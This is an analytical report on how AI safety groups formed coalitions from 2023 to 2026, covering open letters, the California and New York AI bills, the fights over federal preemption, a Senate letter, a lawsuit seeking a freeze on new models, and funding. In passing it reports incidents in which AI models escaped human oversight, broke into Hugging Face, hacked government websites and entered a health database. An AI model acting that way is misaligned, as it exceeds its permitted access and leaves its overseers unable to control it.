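| Extinction statement | Very low: no particular action | Mainly experts and public figures | More than 350 people at launch | Heads of three companies |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Low to moderate: a prohibition, but nobody named to impose it | Anyone | 134,015 people | Largely absent |
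| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Mixed: 33 principles, some exact | Organizations and individuals | More than 40 organizations at launch | Not invited to the drafting |
| AI workers' statement | Moderate: a request to one government, with no deadline | Employees of AI companies | 1,273 people after two days | Anthropic's chief executive and several chief scientists |

The fairest comparison is between the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, because the same institute wrote both and anyone could sign. The Statement on Superintelligence, which was vaguer, drew about four times as many signatories and a much wider political range. But it came out two and a half years later, when AI was more capable and more people were worried about it, so the vaguer wording may not explain the difference.

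Whether company leaders sign a statement seems to depend more on what it would require of their companies than on how vague it is. They signed the extinction statement and the workers' statement, neither of which required their companies to do anything immediately. The Statement on Superintelligence was vague too, but it would have prohibited something several of them were trying to build. A forum post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, urged Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to sign because they had all said they wanted more time or a slower pace.

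The declaration also suggests that a statement doesn't have to be vague to win broad support. It had by far the longest list of demands, yet it united unions, churches and politicians who agree on little else. Most of the demands would fall on AI companies, which had no part in the drafting. The extra demands also gave more groups a reason to join, as the call for mine clearance had done for aid organizations in 1992. A parents' group could sign to protect children, and a union to protect jobs.

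Whittaker's and Ball's choices suggest that the content of a demand matters more than its precision. Whittaker dismissed the extinction statement in 2023 but endorsed the much more detailed declaration, which also dealt with monopolies and privacy. Ball objected to the Statement on Superintelligence but signed the workers' statement after joining OpenAI. His new job may have influenced him, but the workers' request was also easier to carry out than a prohibition.

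Vague wording probably does help attract signatures within one group of possible signers. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks the workers' statement would have lost many signers if it had used the word "stop". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, welcomed the statement but complained that phrases such as "address emerging risks" could mean almost anything. Nobody has tested the effect of wording by showing different versions to similar people. Clearer wording also doesn't guarantee signatures, since *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* describes people who agreed with a proposed statement and still declined to sign it.

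Vague wording also postpones disagreements. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signers who wanted different things. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped the companies would design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Both could sign a request for tools, but they might well oppose a bill requiring companies to use them.

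## Coalitions over AI bills and lawsuits

Organizations that back a bill can't postpone their disagreements as easily as people who sign a statement, because a bill has to specify which companies it covers, what they must do and what happens if they don't. The backers also have to decide what to give up when a governor or committee asks for changes. Joint work on AI laws since 2024 has therefore tested cooperation more than the public declarations did.

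### The sponsors of SB 1047

In California a legislator is the "author" of a bill, but outside organizations can "sponsor" it, usually by helping to draft it and organizing support. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers, be able to shut them down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a company whose model caused severe harm.

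The California Senate Judiciary Committee named three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which does the lobbying for the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement; Encode Justice, now called Encode; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns for economic justice. The three do not seem to have sponsored a bill together before.

Only the Action Fund worked mainly on catastrophic risk, but the bill also served other priorities. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, it would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. Economic Security California Action (2024) welcomed both the testing rules and the "space for public benefit in the field of AI".

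The sponsors also tried not to require supporters to accept their whole account of the danger. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that people who did not find it plausible that an AI would wake up and kill everyone could still support the bill, for example because they worried about hackers using AI to take down critical infrastructure.

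Opponents drew attention to the sponsors' connections. Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation known for its ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement strongly focused on AI's risk to human survival. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporters with such ties by writing, "EA just doing EA things." Having a sponsor from the economic justice movement made it harder to present the bill as the project of one small community.

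The bill gained more supporters as it advanced, including labor organizations, some technology companies, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the final version. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

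Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered models because of their size, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, responded that day in a joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The release lists a press contact for each sponsor and says that supporters would keep working on AI safety laws.

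### From a veto to SB 53

After the veto, AI experts convened by Newsom drew up recommendations. Wiener meanwhile introduced SB 53, which at first would only have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and created CalCompute. According to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the state senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025. In July, Wiener added transparency rules based on the experts' recommendations, as a release from Encode AI (2025) describes. The unanimous vote was therefore for a much narrower bill than the one the Assembly passed 45 to 7 in September. Newsom signed the expanded bill on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

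| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Secure AI Project, Encode, Economic Security California Action |
| Main duties of developers | Test models, be able to shut them down, hire outside auditors | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
| Public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Position of AI companies | Anthropic mildly favorable after amendments; OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed | Anthropic in favor; Meta called the law a positive step once Newsom had signed it |
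| Result | Vetoed | Signed |

The sponsors had to accept more cuts near the end. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies keep some risk assessments from the public. Another amendment barred cities and counties from regulating the same models.

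Two of the three sponsors of SB 1047 also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but the change was smaller than it looks because Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the Action Fund, had moved to Encode. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) presents the two bills as parts of one campaign that lasted several years.

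Encode did much of the recruiting. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes it as one of the main forces behind a letter to Newsom from more than 20 technology and youth safety groups. The signers cited the harm social media had done to children, which gave youth groups their own reason to support a law on catastrophic risk. The work also exposed Encode to some legal trouble. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the group as part of its litigation with Elon Musk, and Calvin said the company had asked for Encode's communications about SB 53.

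SB 53 probably became law after the veto of SB 1047 more because the bill changed than because the coalition grew. SB 1047 also had unions, youth groups and famous scientists behind it, but SB 53 dropped the audits and liability that companies had disliked most. Newsom could also say that he was following his own experts. The partners' main contribution may have been to stay together after the veto and accept a weaker bill.

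### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The act requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, the same cut SB 53's sponsors had accepted.

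New York does not list outside sponsors the way California does, so it is harder to tell who did what for this bill. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes led the effort. ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, organized a letter from more than 150 parents asking Hochul to sign the bill unchanged. As in California, advocates used arguments about children to help build support for a law about catastrophes.

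The legislators have since begun to work together across state lines. In September 2026, Bores, Gounardes and Wiener asked companies to agree on a slower pace, together with Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen, two Illinois lawmakers who had led a similar bill there. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, added that an agreement among companies would not replace state, federal or international action.

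### The fight over preemption

These state laws would have little effect if Congress overrode them. The AI industry has responded to state regulation mainly by seeking preemption, a federal law that overrides or bars state laws on the same subject. On May 14, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a clause in a large budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

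The clause threatened groups that otherwise had little in common. Musicians stood to lose protection against digital copies of their voices, civil rights groups stood to lose rules on automated hiring, and parents stood to lose limits on chatbots. AI safety organizations had less to lose because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was law yet, but the clause would have kept states from passing such laws for a decade.

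Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organized a joint letter within five days. The letter, which is dated May 19 and appears in the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), calls the clause "sweeping." More than 140 organizations signed, including the Alphabet Workers Union, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (an AI policy group) and the Future of Life Institute also campaigned against the clause, so AI safety groups were on the same side as many organizations that had been suspicious of them in 2023.

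Opponents of preemption had an easier task than the sponsors of SB 1047. They only had to agree that Congress should not override state laws, and each could have a different state law in mind. This helps explain how more than 140 groups signed so quickly. It also fits Van Dyke's finding that threats to many constituencies encourage cross-movement coalitions.

The House passed the budget bill with the clause in it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who supported the clause, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law to protect musicians, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions. Blackburn then backed out. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

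The opposition was less united than that vote suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, even Cruz voted for removal. The 140 organizations were also not the only opponents. The California congresswoman Doris Matsui noted in a letter that 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers had publicly objected (Matsui, 2025). Republican governors probably had more influence over Republican senators than a progressive group in Washington did.

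Supporters of preemption tried again in November, when House leaders considered adding it to the annual defense bill and the White House drafted an executive order against state AI laws. Opponents mostly wrote separate letters by constituency instead of one joint letter. On December 2, for instance, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups that protect whistleblowers warned that preemption would threaten insiders who report dangers at AI companies. A senator who ignores a general letter may still pay attention to specialists, and a whistleblower group risks less by signing with its peers than with 140 organizations it doesn't know.

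Congress left preemption out of the defense bill. President Trump signed the executive order that month, but it couldn't cancel state laws by itself, so it directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, says preemption has repeatedly failed in Congress because members of both parties recognize the dangers of AI. Many Republicans also dislike federal interference with the states, whatever they think of AI.

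In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which opponents said would prevent states from regulating AI. Demand Progress again convened the opposition, and more than 130 groups signed its letter, including the service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause and Public Citizen. It had campaigned against the earlier attempts, so it did not have to build a coalition from scratch each time. As of mid-November, Congress had not passed a law regulating AI.

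### Twenty organizations and three demands

By September 2026, the Senate was working on its own framework for AI. On September 16, 20 organizations wrote to its leaders about what any such law should contain. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter and also signed it. The signers made three demands:

- The government, not the companies, should set safety standards for advanced AI, and the standards should be mandatory, binding and enforceable.
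- Independent auditors should have to evaluate advanced models, including before companies use them internally.
- Federal law should be a floor, so that states remain free to add stricter rules.

They called these demands the minimum they would expect. They said whistleblower protections and further safety rules for children's use of chatbots also deserved attention, but did not demand them.

| Kind of organization | Signers |
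|---|---|
| AI safety and AI policy | Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Humans in Control, Secure AI Project |
| Consumer protection and technology policy | Consumer Reports, Demand Progress Action, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Tech Oversight Project |
| Children and young people | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us |
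| Family policy | Institute for Family Studies |
| Good government | Common Cause, Issue One |
| Economic justice and veterans | Economic Security Project Action, CommonDefense.us |

This group was much smaller than the one against preemption, and its members had to agree on more. They endorsed the statement that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". In May 2024, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge had joined three other groups in a letter to two senators about AI. Public Citizen's *Five Leading Consumer, Workers’ Rights and Tech Groups Call for Comprehensive Guardrails* announced the letter and quoted a Public Citizen official who called unchecked AI an "existential threat" to consumers, workers and democracy. By 2026, both organizations were willing to sign a statement about risks to humanity as a whole.

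That summer's incidents probably helped. The signers cited AI models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. This gave consumer groups the familiar reason that companies had released unsafe products and had not been fully open about what went wrong. So the threat may have worked partly by making the groups' accounts of the problem more similar, as defeats seem to have done for suffragists and temperance women.

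The demand about state laws mattered to the partners' trust in each other. An AI safety group might be tempted to accept preemption in exchange for strong federal rules on catastrophic risk. That trade could leave a children's group with nothing, because it would wipe out the state chatbot laws the group had worked for. By signing, the safety groups made it more embarrassing to accept such a deal later. The demand for audits also went further than SB 53, whose sponsors had done without audits.

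At least 12 of the 20 organizations had previously worked with another signer or signed a letter or declaration with one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project had sponsored the California bills. Public Citizen, Common Cause, Common Sense Media, Demand Progress Action, Design It For Us and Economic Security Project Action had all signed the June letter against preemption. Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, has part of that letter's list of signers on its site. The Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies had both backed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and Public Knowledge had signed the 2024 letter with Public Citizen. Some of these ties are weak, since two groups on a list of 130 may never have spoken.

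One signer, Humans in Control (2026), began in January of that year and was too new to have many ties. It ultimately wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people can't control, but it could still sign a letter that asked for less, as some members of the landmine campaign had done.

Two other people with far-reaching goals signed as individuals, without their organizations: Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Bourgon's institute wants a halt, and an organization with that goal might reasonably hesitate to call standards and audits a sufficient minimum. But a staff member may also sign individually because the organization never considered the letter or has a rule against signing. The other three individual signatories were Bores, the AI researcher Alexander Turner,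 and Girish Sastry of Guidelight, one of the nonprofits behind the AI workers' statement.

The names on the letter show one kind of specialization. Several groups signed through separate lobbying arms, usually with "Action" in their names, because US tax law limits how much charities can lobby. The letter does not show who drafted it or who lobbied which senator.

The signers may now find more lawmakers to work with. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* that 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, formed a group on AI safety on November 19. George Whitesides, a California Democrat and one of its leaders, wants the group to refine and endorse bills, so outside coalitions would have an obvious place to take their proposals.

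### A suit against five companies

On November 12, 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. Their request is much more drastic than the Senate letter. They want an order that would stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

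Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI had both signed the Senate letter two months earlier. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online. There is no similar record of all four groups working together.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs cite the companies' own warnings and a series of incidents, including an AI agent that got into an Australian government health database. They argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public's health or property.

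Three legal teams signed the first page of the complaint: the firms Platkin LLP and Gerstein Harrow, and the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Matthew Platkin had been New Jersey's attorney general until early that year. The plaintiffs' role is to give the court a reason to hear the case. A private party can sue under this state law only if it has lost money or property, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that staff time an organization diverts to fight a threat to its mission can count as such a loss. The four groups therefore say that the companies' models forced them to divert resources from other planned work.

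That requirement may help explain why there are only four of them. A plaintiff has to show a loss of its own, so a group that only wants to lend its name to a cause, one of Hula's tag-alongs, is of little use as a plaintiff. A plaintiff may also have to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Many groups that want binding standards also would not ask a judge to freeze an industry.

In early December, three weeks after the nonprofits filed the case, no ruling had been reported. Meta declined to comment at the time of the filing, and the other companies did not immediately respond. Even a sympathetic judge might decide that a halt to AI development is a matter for Congress.

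Some state governments are pursuing similar goals separately. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes suits against OpenAI by Florida and, in October, by a group of eight states. The eight states want penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. A state can bring such a case without waiting for nonprofits to agree on a demand.

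### Demands to candidates

Groups can also try to change who makes the laws. During the 2026 elections their main opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI investors and executives. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates. In April the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organizations, including children's safety, disability rights and AI safety groups, urged Democrats in Congress to reject Leading the Future's endorsement. Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) emphasizes the super PAC's support for preemption and its connections to the Trump administration.

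A rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, started in June with the backing of tech workers and unions. Its *Who we are* describes a "big tent" of union members, parents, AI safety researchers and progressives. The PAC's leaders, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, are experienced progressive organizers. Thomas helped found the women's group UltraViolet, whose political arm signed the June letter against preemption. Guardrails Action, a group with a related name, also signed the letter and appears in the campaign's next step.

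On October 7, Guardrails Action and other progressive groups published their demands to candidates. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that politicians who did not commit to safety regulations would face "active, mobilized opposition". The same day, Guardrails Alliance announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Two were Republicans running in Montana and Arizona. The third, Jimmy Gomez of California, was one of the five Democrats named in the April letter.

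This coalition was broad within the left, but a conservative group would have found it hard to join. Thomas told The New York Times that people could still stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the tech sector, according to Blavity. The Institute for Family Studies could sign a letter about audits and state laws much more easily than endorse that description of a Republican president. US tax law also bars charities from supporting or opposing candidates, which rules out many of the organizations that work together on bills.

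Guardrails Alliance planned to spend $1.2 million on the three races, less than 1 percent of the more than $140 million that Leading the Future had raised. Pressure from tech workers may have had a larger effect. Shortly before the October announcements, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after workers objected. The donation was about twenty times what Guardrails Alliance planned to spend.

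## Which conditions hold among AI safety organizations

No one seems to have systematically studied coalitions among AI safety organizations. The closest work is a book chapter on the wider movement, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, in which Campos and Schiff describe how the sector grew out of a few closely connected intellectual communities and their donors. They also ask what it could learn from older movements about managing conflict and building coalitions. Any judgment about why AI safety organizations cooperate therefore has to rely on lists of signers and sponsors, funding records and studies of researchers.

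The table gives a rough judgment of each condition as of early December 2026.

| Condition | Judgment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political threat | Present | Congress has repeatedly considered preemption, and the industry spends heavily on elections. |
| Political opportunity | Mixed | Democrats won Congress in November, but Trump is still president. |
| Small ideological distance | Mixed | Most groups want binding rules, but they disagree about a pause and about AI companies. |
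| Plentiful resources | Mixed | Total funding is large, but a few donors supply most of it and some groups get very little. |
| Brokers and earlier ties | Present | The same few organizations appear in one joint effort after another. |

### Threats and opportunities

The most alarming threat came from AI systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the Associated Press reports that AI agents have also hacked government websites. The September letter to the Senate, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published, cites that summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" as reasons for binding rules.

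But many of these groups were already cooperating. More than 140 organizations had opposed preemption in May 2025, more than 40 had backed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in early 2026, and more than 130 had signed another letter against preemption in June. The incidents can't explain those efforts, though they may be why some groups then asked for more, including mandatory audits in September and a freeze on new models in November.

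Preemption fits the threat view better, because it endangered many groups' state laws at once and they responded within days. Protest against AI was much less united at the time. In June 2025, the research group Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence that acts of resistance to AI remained "disparate and localized".

Industry money is another shared threat, but AI safety organizations have not responded to it jointly. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, Leading the Future fought Public First, a network of political committees connected to Americans for Responsible Innovation, over a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future wanted to stop Alex Bores, who had led the work on the RAISE Act in the state Assembly. Bores lost despite about $19 million spent in his favor. Leicht adds that such fights scare other politicians away from AI policy. Guardrails Alliance ran a separate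 campaign.

NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. OpenAI was in litigation with Elon Musk and wanted to know who was funding its critics. The subpoenas could have pushed these groups together by giving them a common grievance, or apart by making cooperation riskier, since a group's messages to its partners might end up with OpenAI's lawyers.

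All three groups later took part in joint efforts. Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed the Senate letter, and Legal Advocates helped bring the November lawsuit. The subpoenas evidently did not stop the groups from cooperating, and probably did not bring them together either, since Encode and the Future of Life Institute had already worked together in 2023.

The change of control in Congress is too recent to explain much, although some groups may have expected a Democratic victory and planned for it. The new members take office in January 2027. Supporters of a bill will still need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto it.

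A friendlier Congress might even strain the alliance by making a compromise more likely. Leicht describes an early test, the Great American AI Act, which would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI and strengthened the government's AI testing center. In return for the industry, it would have preempted many state laws. Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, one of its two authors. The safety groups sided with unions and child safety groups that, in Leicht's view, would never have accepted the trade.

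This is better evidence of cooperation than most letters, because the safety groups turned down something they wanted. It is less clear how much they gave up. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks they also expected a better offer later and that the bill was unlikely to pass anyway. They would face a harder choice if a Democratic Congress offered strong federal standards with preemption attached.

### Disagreements among safety groups

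AI safety organizations are similar by most standards. Leicht argues in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that they are much more similar to each other than to any other set of organizations. They disagree mainly about how much to restrict AI development. PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to halt the development of the most advanced systems, while Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Secure AI Project campaign for rules that companies would follow as they continue developing them.

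These positions are compatible for now. PauseAI says its work builds public pressure that would help any serious safety law pass, and it leaves most policy drafting to others. The disagreement would matter more if lawmakers offered modest rules instead of a halt.

The groups also disagree about tactics. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a tradition of quiet work inside AI companies, government and think tanks, and says some newer groups have instead adopted tactics closer to those of climate activists. A group that depends on private meetings with officials may not want to be named alongside a group that protests outside their offices.

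Another dispute is over which partners safety groups should seek. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people in AI safety have long worried that campaigning on jobs or surveillance would push extinction risk out of legislation. The article suggests that campaigning on these issues may instead help get that risk onto the agenda. The Pro-Human AI Declaration took this second approach, and the Senate letter went some way toward it by protecting states' power to pass other AI laws.

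Relations with AI companies may be the most difficult issue. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that many safety research organizations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the companies' models. Critics therefore doubt their independence. Encode helped organize a statement that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed in July, while the Alliance for Secure AI sued both companies in November. Yet both nonprofits signed the Senate letter between those events, so they could agree on what the government should do without agreeing on how to treat the companies.

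### Safety and ethics researchers

The separation between AI safety and AI ethics is easier to measure among researchers than among campaigners. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) maps which researchers in the two fields have written papers together. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They left out researchers with only one paper, so the map covers 4,564 of the 20,690 authors.

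In this network, 83.1 percent of ties joined authors in the same category. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both only because of how the calculation treats a third category, "mixed" authors, whose papers contained keywords from both fields. Mixed authors made up 51 percent of the authors on the map. The two fields are separate, but less so than the overall figure suggests.

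Roytburg and Miller also found that few people link the two fields. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and 58.0 percent of those chains ran through the best-connected 1 percent of authors, or about 46 people. To see how much of this was due to the divide, they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among authors and kept the co-author ties as they were. The figure was still 52.9 percent. The best-connected authors would therefore link almost any two groups in this network, and the divide adds only about five percentage points.

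They also found better evidence of separation. Only 16.9 percent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled.

Such results depend on which papers a researcher includes. A reader of *What holds AI safety together?*, a smaller map of 200 AI safety papers, objected that a few organizations' websites alone probably had 400 to 500 papers.

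In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (March 2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how often researchers in each field discuss the other. They had a language model score 3,555 papers on two scales, for how directly the writers engaged with the other field and how far they combined its concerns with their own. They classified 95.4 percent as "disengagement". In 72 of the remaining 163 papers, the writers acknowledged the other field but kept to a separate agenda. In 59 they looked for shared problems while being open about disagreements, and in 32 they tried to discredit the other side.

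Less than 1 percent of these papers are openly hostile. The 95.4 percent figure does not measure avoidance, however. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper can receive the lowest score on their scale just by not mentioning the other field. Someone writing about a narrow technical problem may have had no reason to mention it.

Researchers also differ in their methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines and tended to value research with human subjects less. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference for both fields, so the gap may be wider among researchers who don't attend it.

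Co-authorship doesn't measure coalitions, because co-authors are individuals who share a research question, and their employers may oppose each other in politics. Public Citizen and Common Cause can work closely with safety groups without publishing any conference papers. None of the 20 organizations on the Senate letter is mainly an AI ethics research group, but the consumer groups on the list work on some of the same harms. The ethics groups' absence doesn't show that they refused, because nobody has published a list of the groups the organizers invited.

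### Money and who controls it

AI safety has much more money than most movements of its size, and its funding is growing quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, though many of its figures are estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
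| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others combined | About $32 million | About $138 million |

These figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The true totals are probably somewhat lower, because some funders give to each other and the figures for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) include other catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 percent of the total in 2025 and 54 percent in 2026.

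AI safety organizations have fewer independent donors than the number of separate funders suggests. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn provided the other $34 million. Both men are backing a new fund, Lightcone Commons.

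A dominant funder can influence organizations without giving them instructions. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars recalls strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars advises large donors and so has a stake in the subject. If many groups ask this question, they may end up with similar positions, which makes cooperation easier. They may also avoid partners they think the funder would dislike.

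Funding varies widely among the groups. PauseAI says it has had under $600,000 since 2023 for work in more than 15 countries. The average grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round was nearly as large, at about $549,000. Redwood Research, which does technical work, got more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. PauseAI can still sign declarations, as it did with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but it has little money to share the work of a long campaign.

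Competition for donors has not stopped similar groups from working together. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a guide to nonprofits that can lobby freely, lists the Secure AI Project, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and PauseAI US as seeking money. The Secure AI Project and the Action Fund each sponsored one of Scott Wiener's AI bills, and both signed the Senate letter. They may find it easier to cooperate because total funding is growing, as Zald and McCarthy would expect.

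There is little sign that funders reward coalitions directly. None of Manifund's 13 profiles describes a grant program for advocacy groups that campaign together. The clearest reward for joint work between rivals is a prize of $5 million to $20 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced for AI companies that help inspect each other's security.

Some funders pay for contact between the AI safety and AI ethics fields. The Future of Life Institute gave $1.95 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose conference brings the two together. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a separate "fairness" track, which recommended about $8 million in 2026. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh among that track's grant evaluators.

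Organizations also influence each other's funding. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute evaluated grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. In 2026 the fund asked nine outside organizations, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, to comment on 30 to 35 disputed grants. According to its *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the fund especially wants comments from groups working in the same area as the grant. The panel can't veto grants, but a group that might need a rival's good opinion next year has a reason to avoid quarreling with that rival in public.

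This could soon change. Leicht expects employees of AI companies to donate large sums to politics once their companies go public, and warns that the few established advocacy groups have a strong incentive to protect their position. Leicht wants donors to create more organizations with different politics, and would welcome some conflict between them. New organizations might attract partners who distrust the existing groups, but they would also increase competition among safety organizations.

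### Groups that keep turning up

A few organizations have taken part in many of the joint efforts since 2023. Encode wrote a letter with the Future of Life Institute, sponsored both California bills, signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration and the Senate letter, and helped organize the AI workers' statement. Public Citizen signed the 2024 letter to two senators, the declaration, the June letter against preemption and the Senate letter, and then joined the lawsuit. Encode has ties to safety groups and AI companies' staff, and Public Citizen has ties to consumer groups and unions. The movement would probably remain connected if either withdrew, because several other groups also work with both sides.

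People carry ties between organizations too, as Nathan Calvin did by moving to Encode and Bourgon does by signing statements and evaluating grants.

Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) names four plaintiffs, and 20 organizations signed the Senate letter. Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI are on both lists, so the two coalitions share two of their 22 organizations, or 9 percent.

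| Coalitions compared | Sizes | In both | In either | Overlap | Share of the smaller coalition in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit and Senate letter | 4 and 20 | 2 | 22 | 9% | 50% |
| SB 1047 sponsors and SB 53 sponsors | 3 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 50% | 67% |
| SB 1047 sponsors and Senate letter | 3 and 20 | 2 | 21 | 10% | 67% |
| SB 53 sponsors and Senate letter | 3 and 20 | 2 | 21 | 10% | 67% |
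| SB 53 sponsors and lawsuit | 3 and 4 | 0 | 7 | 0% | 0% |
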